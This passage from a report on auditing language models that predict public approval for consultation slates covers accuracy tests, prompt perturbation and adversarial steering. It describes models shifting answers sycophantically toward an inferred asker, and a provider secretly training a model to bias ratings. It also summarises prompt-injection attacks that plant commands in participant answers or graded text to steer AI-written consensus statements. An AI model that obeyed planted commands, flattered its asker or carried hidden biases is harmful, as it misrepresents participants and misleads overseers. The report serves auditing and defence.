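Fish and colleagues tested their discriminative query on the 100 participants in the abortion pilot, each of whom had rated five statements. They hid one of the five ratings and had the model predict it. The model ordered 86.7 percent of pairs of ratings correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

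This is a good result, but a model can earn part of such a score by favoring popular statements. If nearly everyone prefers a moderate statement to an extreme one, a model will usually get that pair right without any information about the participant. An auditor repeating the test should report how often a ranking by popularity alone gets the order right. The auditor should also report the model's accuracy on pairs where a participant departs from the majority, because a proportional slate is meant to serve those participants.

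As in their chatbot pilot, Fish and colleagues showed the finished slate to a new sample of 100 US residents, but this time they matched the statements to equal-sized blocs of people. Without relying on any predictions, they found that 84 people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well", the midpoint of the scale.

The evidence for PROSE is thinner. Boehmer and colleagues report an 84 percent success rate in telling statements people had voted for from ones they had voted against, but this figure comes from only 51 Polis users, so the confidence interval is wide (72.5 to 92.1 percent).

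Averaging over five statements on each side also makes the test easier than comparing single statements, because some errors cancel. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, a model that orders 84 percent of these averages correctly would order only about 67 percent of single pairs correctly. This makes PROSE's predictions look much less accurate than the 86.7 percent in the abortion pilot. The gap wouldn't be surprising, since the pilot's model had example ratings and answers to a purpose-built survey, while PROSE had only the comments people left on Polis. But the two tests used different topics and measures, so the comparison is rough. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one might do better.

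A bigger problem is that Boehmer and colleagues also used GPT-4o, with a different prompt, to score user satisfaction with the finished slates. Their paper reports that PROSE beat four other methods on all four of its datasets, in both satisfaction and proportionality. But if the model makes the same mistakes under both prompts, slates built on those mistakes will score well. In the running example, the model might well repeat its mistaken prediction of 70 for the objectors, and the evaluation would then count 100 badly represented people as satisfied.

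Each prompt was wrong about eight of the 51 Polis users, and four of those users were the same for both prompts. If the errors had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about one person. Four people are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that a second prompt isn't an independent check. A model from another company might be more independent, though it would have been trained on much of the same text. The real remedy is to show people the competing slates and ask which one represents them better.

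### Tests of digital twins

Most outside evidence comes from studies of digital twins and other simulated survey respondents. A digital twin is a language model that is given detailed information about a real person and instructed to answer as that person would. An extrapolating model does something similar, but it can use what consultation participants wrote about the topic itself, while a twin usually relies on more general information.

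The best-known favourable result comes from Park and colleagues (2024), who used interviews to build twins of 1,052 people. *AI-generated survey data*, a summary of the research, reports a normalised accuracy of 0.85 for the twins on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The interview-based twins did no better than simpler simulations in economic games, where people decide how to share or invest money.

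Another research group surveyed 2,058 people in the United States, who spent an average of 2.4 hours answering more than 500 questions in four waves. The last wave repeated some earlier tasks to establish a test–retest ceiling. Based on their first analyses, the researchers thought that twins built from the data could predict both individuals and averages well.

The twins did much worse on new tasks. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared them with their human counterparts in 19 studies whose plans the researchers had registered in advance. The studies covered 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The correlation between a twin's answers and the person's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model with no information about the person. The paper describes five distortions: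 the twins leaned on stereotypes, differed too little from one another, represented some kinds of people better than others, showed ideological bias and behaved more rationally than people do.

The normalised accuracy of 0.85 and the correlation of 0.2 differ partly because they measure different things. If 80 percent of people agree with a statement, a model that predicts "agree" for everyone is right 80 percent of the time without knowing who disagrees. A high correlation requires the model to predict how people differ. The two results also come from different questions, since the General Social Survey has asked many of its questions for decades and published the results, while the 19 studies were new. A slate depends on differences between people and on new statements, so the correlation of 0.2 is the more relevant result.

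*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, a 2024 study, found the same pattern in an older model, ChatGPT. The averages of its simulated answers closely matched those of a major American election survey, but about half of the statistical relationships between people's characteristics and their answers were wrong, and some had the opposite sign.

### Tests against elections and polls

Verasight's Senate test is unusual because nobody could have known the answers when the forecasts were made. For each of 14 competitive races in 2026, the company drew 1,000 simulated voters from a detailed model of the state's population. It had GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, estimate how likely each voter was to support each candidate, and froze the forecasts five weeks before the election.

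| | Simulated voters | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the two parties (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

Verasight concludes that simulation did not match real polls, even on elections, which are arguably its best case. That is fair, but the result is less one-sided than it sounds. Polls also did poorly that year, and the two methods differed by only one race in how many winners they predicted correctly. Much of the simulation's extra error was a uniform lean. Subtracting each method's average lean leaves typical errors of about 6 points for the simulation and 5 for the polls.

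A bias that raised every candidate statement's predicted rating by the same amount would not change which one is chosen for a slate. But a model might overrate only one kind of statement, such as those that favour strict rules, which would change the choice. Nobody can measure either bias until some human answers are available.

When Morris and colleagues increased the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. Newer models, combinations of models and live news didn't improve the results, and sometimes made them worse.

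Giving the model more information about each person has had mixed effects. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, richer profiles did not reliably reduce errors, and the model missed by 11.3 points on an immigration question. In *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, Morris and Leff found errors averaging 19.8 points on consumer questions. The model badly overestimated heavy coffee drinking, among other habits. Telling it about related behaviour reduced some of those errors, which is mildly encouraging for extrapolating models because they receive answers on closely related matters.

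In September 2026, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center similarly reported that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). An organiser who relied on such twins would therefore serve some participants worse than others, even if the overall numbers looked acceptable.

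### Do models exaggerate differences between groups?

Pew and Verasight found subgroup errors in opposite directions. Pew's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. In its Senate test, Verasight compared its simulated voters with the CNN Voter Poll and found that the simulation generally got the direction of the differences right, with a correlation of 0.79, but made them too small. The largest errors were for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

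The choice of model may be part of the explanation. In Verasight's 2025 test, GPT-4o-mini exaggerated Black respondents' disapproval of Trump by 15 points, as Futurism reported. A year later, GPT-6-sol understated differences. However, Verasight had also changed its questions and method, so this doesn't show that newer models behave differently.

How a tester turns the model's output into an answer could matter just as much. Suppose 70 percent of younger people and 40 percent of older people support a rule, a gap of 30 points. The model gives each younger person a 65 percent chance of supporting it and each older person a 45 percent chance. Averaging these probabilities produces a gap of 20 points, which is too small. If the tester instead records only each person's most likely answer, every younger person supports the rule and every older person opposes it, so the same model produces a gap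 of 100 points. Verasight used probabilities, which fits its finding. Recording only the most likely answer could explain Pew's nearly universal answers, though they could have other causes.

The discriminative query in generative social choice also averages over probabilities, so an auditor should expect it to understate differences. A system that uses a single rating from the model might exaggerate them.

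The profiles differed as well. Verasight adjusted its simulated population to match the 2024 election results and national figures on party identification, which should help keep members of a demographic group from all answering like the same partisan. A profile with little beyond age, sex and race leaves more room for stereotypes. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees methods at the Pew Research Center, said in May 2026 that AI-generated estimates stereotype groups and understate disagreement. These errors can easily occur together, because a model that gives every member of a group the same answer removes the variety within groups and can widen the gaps between them.

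Whether a model overstates or understates the gap between groups probably also depends on the question. Some groups vote very differently, so a model can understate the gap by a lot. On many policy questions these groups hardly differ, so almost any stereotype will overstate the gap.

There is little direct evidence for any of these explanations, because the two organisations changed everything at once. A cleaner test would keep the same people and questions and vary the model, the way answers are recorded and the kind of profile. Two options for each would make eight combinations, and a tester could run them all using existing human answers.

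Both kinds of error can distort a slate. Understated differences make a minority look like everyone else, as with the objectors in the running example. Exaggerated differences can lead the slate to include a statement that few people want. For example, if the model predicts that nearly all participants over 65 want chatbots to avoid medical topics, the slate could include that statement even though most of them would rate it poorly. An auditor who found exaggeration in one system and corrected for it in another could easily make the second system worse.

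### Why one pass mark is not enough

The Artificial Societies Benchmark has eleven tests for simulated populations and, by design, no single pass mark. The results above show why one number would mislead. A simulation that gets within four points of the population average but misses small groups by 30 points might be good enough for a company that wants a rough estimate of national opinion, but it would be a poor basis for a proportional slate. If scores were averaged over many tests, good results on the others could hide this failure.

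The alternative is to base the accuracy standard on the decision. In the running example, the ban's true score is 30 points higher than the wellbeing statement's, so the model will choose correctly if its errors in the two scores add up to less than 30. They added up to 50, and it chose the wrong statement. If the true scores were closer, smaller errors could change the winner. The organiser won't know the true scores in advance, but it can see how close the predicted scores are and ask for human ratings wherever a plausible error would change the winner.

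The auditor should set these standards before seeing the results. Otherwise the provider can argue afterwards that the failed tests were unimportant, and with eleven tests it will usually have some good results to point to.

### New questions about AI conduct

The outside tests mostly concern elections, familiar political issues and consumer habits. Opinions on rules for AI systems are harder to predict, because models have less polling to learn from and party loyalty is a weaker predictor of people's answers. Verasight's second report found that simulated respondents failed on most novel questions. A model has more information to extrapolate from when people have just written about chatbots, but nobody has shown how far this makes up for the limited polling and the weaker link to party loyalty.

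Many people also haven't made up their minds about such rules, which makes scores harder to interpret. Suppose people who are asked an unfamiliar yes-or-no question twice give the same answer only 55 percent of the time. Random guessing would match 50 percent of their answers, giving it a normalised accuracy of 91 percent (50 divided by 55). For unfamiliar questions, an auditor should report the raw accuracy, the ceiling and the accuracy of guessing.

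Held-out ratings also capture what people think on the day they answer. Someone might support chatbot companions in a survey but turn against them after a relative becomes attached to one, or after an hour of discussion with other participants. A model could predict the first reaction perfectly and still be wrong about the considered opinion. Organisers who want considered opinions would have to collect the held-out answers from people who have already taken part in the discussion.

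When the questions are about AI conduct, a model's predictions might reflect the rules its provider trained it to follow rather than the views of the people whose ratings it predicts. The existing tests don't address this possibility. An auditor could check for it by including statements that contradict the provider's published policies. If the model predicts lower ratings for those statements than people gave, but predicts ratings of comparable statements accurately, its training may be influencing its predictions.

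Finally, an auditor can compare ratings only for statements that have been written. If the model never writes a ban on companions, for example, there is no predicted rating to check, and the comparison will not reveal the omission. To look for such omissions, the auditor can ask each held-out participant to write the rule they most want, have other participants rate a selection of those rules, and check whether any would have beaten the statements on the slate.

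## Experiments that change the prompt, the input or the model version

A held-out comparison scores one prompt on one version of a model. The slate might have been different if the provider had reworded the instructions, listed participants' answers in another order or used last month's version. A perturbation test measures how much such choices affect the slate.

### How to build the test

The auditor makes one change and holds everything else fixed, including the participants and the statements. The model predicts every rating before and after the change. The auditor then compares the two predictions for each person, because comparing only the averages would hide shifts in opposite directions.

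Before changing anything, the auditor has to measure how much predictions vary between identical runs, because many systems choose a model's words partly at random. Predictions should hardly vary if the system uses a discriminative query that averages over the model's probabilities, but they could vary a lot if it takes a single rating from the model. The auditor can attribute a difference to the change only if it is larger than this variation.

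How far the predictions ought to move depends on whether participants would see the change.

| Change | Do participants see it? | Correct shift |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated run | No | None |
| New wording of the instructions to the model | No | None |
| New order of a participant's answers in the prompt | No | None |
| New model version | No | None, unless it corrects an error |
| New wording of a statement | Yes | The same as in people |
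| New order or labels for the rating scale | Yes | The same as in people |

For changes that participants see, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, subtract the human shift from the model's:

error = (average prediction after − before) − (average human answer after − before)

Suppose the auditor compares "chatbots should be forbidden from giving medical advice" with "chatbots should not be allowed to give medical advice". The two statements mean the same thing, but survey researchers have found that people can answer such pairs differently. The auditor shows each wording to 200 randomly chosen participants, who give the first an average of 48 out of 100 and the second 54. The model predicts 52 and 53. The change in wording raised the participants' average by 6 points and the model's prediction by 1, so the model's error in predicting the effect is −5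 points.

However, if the ratings have a standard deviation of 25, the human shift has a margin of error of about ±5, and the model's error could be from about 0 to −10. Narrowing the margin to ±2 would take 1,200 people per wording, which is more than the whole consultation has. Changes that participants never see are much easier to test, because the correct shift is zero and the auditor needs no human answers.

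### When predictions should move

Steady predictions can also be wrong. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes an experiment by Schröder and colleagues in which small rewordings changed the meaning of moral scenarios. People changed their judgments, but language models gave nearly identical ratings to both versions. This fault would be serious in a consultation about rules, because one word can change what a rule requires. "A chatbot may tell parents what a teenager has written" is a different rule from "a chatbot must tell parents what a teenager has written". A model that predicts 60 for both looks stable, but its predictions can't show which rule people want.

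Chidichimo and colleagues, most of whom work at the simulation company Artificial Societies, go further and count it as a failure whenever a model's answers are more stable than people's. In one of their tests, people gave the same answer to two paraphrases about 85 percent of the time, while eight of the nine models did so 100 percent of the time.

This standard suits simulated respondents, whose answers should vary as much as real people's do, but not an extrapolating model, which predicts a person's expected rating. If a participant's answers to two paraphrases differ only by chance, the best prediction is the same for both. The auditor should require the model's prediction to change only when the new wording shifts people's answers in a consistent direction.

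Even some consistent shifts in human answers are not worth reproducing. When a US election survey reversed the answer options on a question about attention to politics, the share of people choosing one answer fell by 4.4 points. The same reversal moved one model's figure by 10.6 points and three others' by half a point or less. A slate shouldn't depend on which end of a scale came first, so an organiser would do better to randomise the order for participants and require no shift from the model.

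### Which changes have moved models

Most published experiments are about simulated respondents or a model's own opinions. They can help an auditor choose which changes to try, but they are less useful for predicting how large the effects will be in a model that extrapolates stakeholder preferences.

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the template for comparing models with people. The researchers wrote 2,578 pairs of survey questions. In some pairs, the second version had a change that tends to sway people, such as a reversed list of options. In others, it had only typos or scrambled letters, which people ignore. Nine models answered each version 50 times. None matched the human pattern on all five kinds of survey effect, and the misspellings changed the answers of all nine. However, the human patterns came from earlier studies of other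 questions and gave only the direction of the expected shift, so an auditor would need people to answer the same pairs as the model.

A common remedy for order effects is to put the options in every possible order and average the results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tried this on 43 models with 25 questions from a US census survey. Before averaging, every model substantially favoured or avoided the option labelled "A". Averaging removed that bias, but the resulting answers were spread almost evenly over the options and were, on average, no closer to the census results than to an even spread. Many of these models were small and none had information about a particular respondent, so an extrapolating model should do better. Still, a provider that reports stable predictions after averaging should also report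 how much those predictions differ between participants.

The order in which a prompt lists details about a person also affects the model's estimates. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the profiles of 200 survey respondents, shuffled the details 100 times, and compared the estimated support for 30 policies across the shuffles. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates for a policy ranged from 5.9 to 19.9 points.

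Those are the extremes of 100 runs. The typical variation was much smaller, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 4 points. Some of this variation may be ordinary randomness, so an auditor repeating the experiment should also run one fixed order 100 times for comparison. The draft paper covers many models, but this test used only GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long out of date.

An auditor can test a model without human answers by removing a detail from the profile it is given. If a profile doesn't mention gender, the expected rating is a weighted average of the expected ratings for a man and a woman with that profile (leaving other genders aside), so it must lie between the two. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, applied this rule to simulated ratings of how harmful various claims were. Only 20 percent of 64 combinations of model, prompt and topic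 passed. In the rest, the rating with no gender given fell outside the range between the men's and women's ratings. At least one of the three ratings must be wrong in those cases, although the check can't show which.

A model may mistake a rule for chatbots for an instruction to follow. When Chidichimo and colleagues asked Gemma 4, an open model from Google, to rate the personality item "Tell the truth", it gave no rating in 478 of 512 requests and asked for a phrase to rate instead, apparently because it had treated the item as a command. An auditor could test for this by comparing the predictions, and the share of requests that return no rating, for "Tell users the truth" and "Chatbots should tell users the truth".

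The asker's identity can have a larger effect than any of these. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put 500 politically divisive survey questions to six models. Without any cue about the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose by only 10 to 17 points. The conservative cue moved the answers about eight times as far as the progressive one. Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, since answers that already lean left have less room to move further left.

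These were the models' own answers, and their predictions of someone else's rating may depend less on who is asking. But an organiser's prompt might well mention who is running the consultation, so the auditor could name a technology company in one version and a church or a civil liberties group in others. The participants have already answered, so their predicted ratings should stay the same. The auditor should also try cues from both political sides, because these models would have looked fairly steady in a test with only the progressive cue.

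### How often the slate changes

A two-point shift in predictions may leave the slate untouched, or it may remove a minority's only statement. The auditor can measure this directly by rerunning the selection with many equivalent prompts. In the running example, the test could work as follows:

1. The auditor writes ten versions of the instructions and has outside readers confirm that they mean the same thing. Combined with the 24 possible orders of a participant's four written answers and two page layouts, these make 480 prompts. The auditor draws 50 at random.
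2. The auditor keeps the 124 candidate statements from the original run and adds them in the same rounds. If the model wrote new candidates each time, the auditor couldn't tell whether the writing or the predictions had changed the slate.
3. The provider reruns the selection with each prompt. This takes about 6.7 million predictions but no new human answers.
4. The auditor counts how many of the 50 slates include each statement from the original slate, and identifies the participants who lose out when one disappears.

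Suppose the provider has improved its model, which now predicts that the 100 objectors would rate the ban on chatbot companions 72 instead of 50. The wellbeing statement still scores 70, so the ban narrowly wins a place on the original slate. The 50 reruns might then give these results, with the other 18 statements surviving every time:

| Number of slates | Privacy statement | Ban on companions |
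|---|---|---|
| 17 | Original | Included |
| 14 | Replaced by a near-copy | Included |
| 11 | Original | Missing |
| 8 | Replaced by a near-copy | Missing |

The slate changes in 33 of the 50 runs (66 percent). In 14 of those runs, the only change is that one privacy statement replaces another with almost the same meaning. The other 19 are more serious because the ban disappears and the process matches the objectors to the wellbeing statement, which they would actually rate 30. Those 19 runs are 38 percent of the total, with a margin of error of about ±13 points for a sample of 50 prompts.

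To see which participants lose out, the auditor should group them by what they wrote rather than by their predicted ratings, because the test has raised doubts about those ratings.

The ban is vulnerable because its lead is small. Suppose that changing the prompt shifts the difference between the two scores by a normally distributed random amount with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. A 2-point lead would then reverse in about 38 percent of prompts, but a 20-point lead in only about one in a thousand. An auditor who can't do 50 full reruns could therefore start with the comparisons that had the smallest leads in the original log.

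The ban's survival in 31 of 50 runs doesn't show whether it deserves its place, because all 50 prompts could share the same error. Human ratings can settle the question. In this example, the true scores are far apart, at 90 and 60. Perhaps the slate-change measure is best used to find the few statements that an organiser should ask people to rate.

A second set of runs should let the model write new candidates, since the provider's prompts affect that step too. The wording will differ each time, so the auditor would have people read the slates and count how many contain any form of ban on companions.

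### What counts as a pass

If the ban had survived all 50 runs, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that it would survive with at least 94 percent of the 480 prompts. This would rule out the choice of prompt from that set as the reason the ban was on the slate. The result wouldn't apply to other kinds of prompt, and the predictions could still be wrong. Shor and colleagues found that models relied heavily on party stereotypes, which can produce the same answer under every prompt.

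Someone has to decide how much change is acceptable. Chidichimo and colleagues say that anyone claiming a model is equivalent to people must set a tolerance for the intended use in advance. The provider shouldn't choose it, because a lenient tolerance makes its product look better. The auditor is also a poor choice, because its statistical expertise doesn't give it the authority to decide how much risk a minority should bear.

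The organiser should therefore set the tolerance, since it answers to the participants for the result. Because it also has an interest in the model passing, it should consult participants and publish the tolerance before the test. For example, it could require that no statement disappear from more than two of the 50 slates unless a near-copy replaces it. Under that rule, the privacy statement would pass and the ban would fail. The auditor should publish the full counts so that critics can apply a stricter rule.

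After a failure, the provider could average each prediction over all 50 prompts. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one wording, and it prevents an organiser that dislikes the ban from picking one of the 19 prompts that remove it. Averaging doesn't correct errors that the prompts share.

*When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) reports that simulated personas vary systematically between prompts with the same meaning. An analysis that ignores this variation can make an effect of the prompt's wording look like a real difference between two statements. Adding more participants wouldn't solve the problem, because the same wording affects everyone's predictions. The paper proposes a statistical test that remains valid despite the variation.

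### Why each model update needs a new test

An update can make a model more accurate on one topic but not on another. Neumann and colleagues gave the same prompts to successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared the simulated gap between men's and women's ratings with the gap in human ratings. On abortion, the June 2023 version exaggerated the gap by 1.14 rating points, and the November version by only 0.10. On illegal immigration, the June version exaggerated the gap by 0.56 points, and the November version understated it by the same amount.

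The abortion result shows why an auditor shouldn't fail an update just because its predictions changed, although Neumann and colleagues treat stability across updates as a sign of quality. A change in predictions is a reason to repeat the held-out comparison. The auditor can reuse the earlier human ratings if it has kept them private.

An unchanged overall score does not justify skipping the new test either. In Shor and colleagues' results, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 mini have almost the same typical error in estimating support for policies.

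| Median error, in percentage points | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| All parties, weighted by size | 15.7 | 16.0 |
| Democrats | 10.4 | 10.9 |
| Independents | 11.2 | 20.7 |
| Republicans | 29.2 | 19.0 |

An organiser that switched from the older model to the newer one would represent Republicans better and independents much worse. Switching to another company's model can also change the overall error. *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (FlowingData, 2025) reports that errors ranged from 4 to 23 points in Verasight's 2025 comparison of several models on two political questions.

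Companies sometimes change a model without changing its name. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* found that the same prompt gave significantly different results in ChatGPT over three months. A provider should therefore use one dated version for the whole consultation, and the auditor should name that version in its findings. The auditor could also rerun a fixed set of 500 predictions every week. If the predictions change more than they normally do between two runs on the same day, the model or the software around it has probably changed, and the earlier test results may no longer apply.

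## Experiments in which someone tries to steer the prediction

In the running example, 19 of the 50 equivalent prompts dropped the ban on companions, so an organiser who dislikes the ban and tries five prompts has about a 91 percent chance of finding one that drops it. An adversarial test measures what someone with that motive could achieve.

### Who could steer the result

| | What they can see | What they can change |
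|---|---|---|
| Participants | The questions, their own answers and any published description of the method | Their own written answers and example ratings |
| Organiser | Every submission, every prediction and the slate before publication | The questions, the prompts, the candidate statements and the choice of which run to publish |
| Provider | Whatever passes through the model, and the model's internals | The model itself, through training or hidden instructions |

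*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* separates attacks that need only a user's access from those that need more, and suggests that ordinary security protocols can limit the second kind. Such protocols keep outsiders away from the system, but the organiser and the provider already have access to it.

A discriminative query uses one person's answers, so a dishonest submission should change only that person's predicted ratings. The generative query is more vulnerable. Fish and colleagues had the model summarise each participant's answers and then write a statement from the summaries of a whole group. They also grouped participants by how well they matched 50 points drawn at random from those summaries, so one person's words could affect how everyone else was grouped. If a command in someone's answers made it into the summary, it might change the candidate statement written for the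 group. That candidate would still need high predicted ratings from other people to win, so the more likely harm is that the model never writes a statement it otherwise would have, such as one proposing a ban on companions.

An organiser can steer the result without changing a prompt. Suppose it adds a mild statement about companion chatbots, and the model wrongly predicts that the 100 objectors would rate the statement 92. This would remove the objectors from the pool, just as the wellbeing statement did. It could also happen without bad intent. An organiser who tries a hundred wordings and keeps the one with the highest predicted approval is manually doing the kind of optimisation that *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) warns about.

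A provider could train the model to overrate, by five points, every statement that favours fewer restrictions. An auditor could detect this bias by comparing the model's predictions with held-out human ratings, as long as the provider didn't give auditors special treatment. Rewording the prompt wouldn't expose it, because the bias would be present under every wording. If prediction errors had a standard deviation of 25 points, the auditor would need about 400 human ratings of statements that favour fewer restrictions and 400 of other statements for an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias.

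### A test with twenty submissions

The auditor works on a copy of the consultation, so the test can't affect the real result. A test of what participants could do might run as follows:

1. The auditor states a goal, such as getting a statement that favours fewer restrictions onto the slate. Another team pursues the opposite goal, because a model may be easier to push in one direction.
2. The auditor sets a budget of 20 of the 2,000 submissions, 40 hours of work and 500 trial predictions.
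3. Twenty volunteers submit honest answers and rate the candidate statements. The auditor runs the process several times on these honest submissions to measure its normal variation.
4. The volunteers rewrite their answers to serve the goal. Everyone else's submissions stay the same.
5. The auditor reruns the process with the original 124 candidates and records the shift in each statement's predicted approval. In a further set of runs the model writes new candidates, and people check whether the slate has changed in substance.

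Repeating the test with 5, 40 and 100 submissions would show the smallest number that changes the slate, which is more useful to an organiser than a single pass or fail result.

Predictions sometimes shift for legitimate reasons. If a participant reads about a teenager who became dependent on a chatbot and turns against AI companions, the predictions should change too. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) proposes that a change in an automated decision is legitimate only if it comes from a change in the facts, made by a source with the authority to supply them. Any other change counts as manipulation. Wang, Chi and Jiang checked an earlier attack that was evaluated without this distinction and found that 99 of its 125 successes had added new facts, so some of the changed decisions may have been correct.

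In a consultation, each participant is the authority on their own opinions. The auditor can therefore compare the prediction with the person:

steering = change in predicted rating − change in the person's own rating

The twenty volunteers haven't changed their minds, so the second term is about zero and steering accounts for the whole shift. In a control group, another twenty people read a short factual briefing, rewrite their answers honestly and rate the statements again. If the briefing raises their ratings of the ban by 15 points, the predictions should also rise by about 15. A model whose predictions moved for neither group would be hard to steer, but it would also not be using what people write.

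The other 1,980 participants provide a second control that needs no human ratings. Their answers haven't changed, so their predicted ratings of the original candidates shouldn't change beyond normal variation. If they do, the hostile text is affecting predictions about other people. Wang and colleagues' defence uses a similar comparison. It runs the decision again without the text from unauthorised sources and keeps that answer, which blocked every attack they replayed. It can't protect the prediction for the person who wrote the hostile text, because removing that text would leave the model nothing to predict from.

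People, rather than language models, should judge whether the attacked slate represents participants worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that language models used as judges can score well on ordinary data but become unreliable on text produced under attack.

### The closest experiments

The experiments below tested systems that share some parts with a language model that predicts public approval. None tested such a model, and no such test appears to have been published.

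*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* contains the nearest test of AI-mediated deliberation. It used opinions from a 2023 British experiment in which small groups answered policy questions and a model wrote a consensus statement for each group. The paper replaced one of each group's three to six opinions with an attack text, across 62 questions and seven small or inexpensive models. Attacks in favour of a policy moved 79 percent of ambiguous consensus statements to agreement, and 58 percent of statements that had opposed the policy. Attacks against a policy succeeded less often, with 49 percent of ambiguous statements and 35 percent of supportive ones. Direct orders worked better than emotional appeals or invented statistics. For nearly every model, attacks that suited right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than attacks that suited left-wing parties favouring independence.

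These figures probably overstate what an attacker could do to a large consultation. The attacker in the experiment controlled one opinion in five, or 20 percent of the input, whereas the twenty volunteers control 1 percent. The experiment also compared each attack with the original opinions rather than with a sincere opinion on the attacker's side. A sincere opinion would also have moved some evenly divided groups.

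In attacks on one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, the consensus changed position in 57.9 percent of cases. It still changed in 47.7 percent after a detector removed more than 99 percent of the attack texts and none of the genuine opinions. Most of the remaining changes must therefore have another cause, such as the model's difficulty in working out what the majority thinks. Training the model to count the opinions before writing, together with the other defences, cut the figure to 20.2 percent. Even with no attack, the trained model took a different position from the original in about 15 percent of cases. An auditor who skipped the repeated honest runs could easily attribute changes to an attack when the model's unreliability caused them.

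Results are worse for language models that grade text. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review, describes a benchmark of 15 attack methods on 12 models. One attack that combined several tricks succeeded every time against three open models. Changing only the prompt template shifted a model's robustness by up to 40 percentage points, so an auditor has to test attacks on the exact prompt that the organiser will use. The attacker in these systems usually writes the text that the model grades, which corresponds to the candidate statement in a consultation. The results are therefore more relevant to organisers, and to platforms where participants write the candidate statements, than to someone answering survey questions.

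Some providers train a model on people's ratings instead of putting their answers in a prompt, and dishonest ratings then become training data. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study this case mathematically. In a simple version of one of their examples, two people choose between rules A and B:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
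|---|---|---|
| First person, true | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second person, true | 0.5 | 0 |
| First person, as misreported | 0 | 0.75 |

With honest reports, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first person pretends to dislike a feature of A that they don't care about, B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first person gains a quarter of a point and the other loses half a point. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one dishonest rater can make the outcome of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They ran no experiment with people, so the proof doesn't show how often this would happen.

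*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for effect sizes on real votes. It uses more than 100,000 votes from LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Adding strategic votes equal to less than 2 percent of the total could raise many of the 55 chatbots by two or three places. With 10 percent, some rose by as many as 20. Votes on pairs that didn't include the favoured chatbot also helped, because they weakened its rivals. Chatbots just below a cluster of close competitors were the easiest to move, much as a slate is easy to change when leads are small. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, which is a reason to state an attacker's budget as a share of submissions.

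Fleisig and colleagues also raised chatbots by up to 15 places by adding ten copies of a well-chosen competitor, though most gains were between one and seven places. This method wouldn't transfer directly to generative social choice, where copies of one statement don't affect another's score and competing statements matter only because they take people out of the pool.

Community Notes, the system on the social network X that publishes user-written corrections to posts, is closer to an approval predictor. Its algorithm uses a statistical model, not a language model, to model each rating from the rater's leniency, the note's quality and how well their viewpoints match. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the real algorithm on 10,750 simulated raters. Once about 12 percent of the raters consistently marked down helpful notes,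 the algorithm published no helpful notes. Below about 10 percent, a filter that drops raters who often disagree with the consensus largely contained the damage.

Twelve percent of 2,000 participants would be 240 people, far above the budget of twenty. But the filter would be a poor model for a consultation, because it would probably drop the 100 objectors along with the manipulators.

Steering a single prediction from one end of the scale to the other is enough to make the approximate theoretical guarantee for slates empty. Boehmer and colleagues also simulated errors more like those a deliberate adversary would introduce. Their thorough algorithm outperformed the fast one by a wider margin than it did with random errors. An organiser worried about manipulation therefore has a reason to use the thorough algorithm, even though it is slower.

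### What direct voting would already allow

People can also manipulate a vote that involves no model. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers voting rules that pick one winner from at least three possible outcomes without using chance. If voters can rank the outcomes in any order, then either one voter always decides the result or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. The theorem can also cover votes on slates if each possible slate is treated as one outcome.

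The slate process gives people a reason to hide their support for popular statements. Suppose the participants rate every statement themselves. A privacy statement gets 92 from 160 people and 95 from 20 of the objectors to companions. Its 100th-highest rating is 92, so it beats the ban, which scores 90. The 100 people who rated the privacy statement highest then leave the pool, including those 20 objectors. Only 80 supporters of the ban remain, and its score drops to 10. If the 20 objectors had lied and rated the privacy statement 50, it would still have won with 92, and the ban would have kept all its supporters and been added to the slate in the next round.

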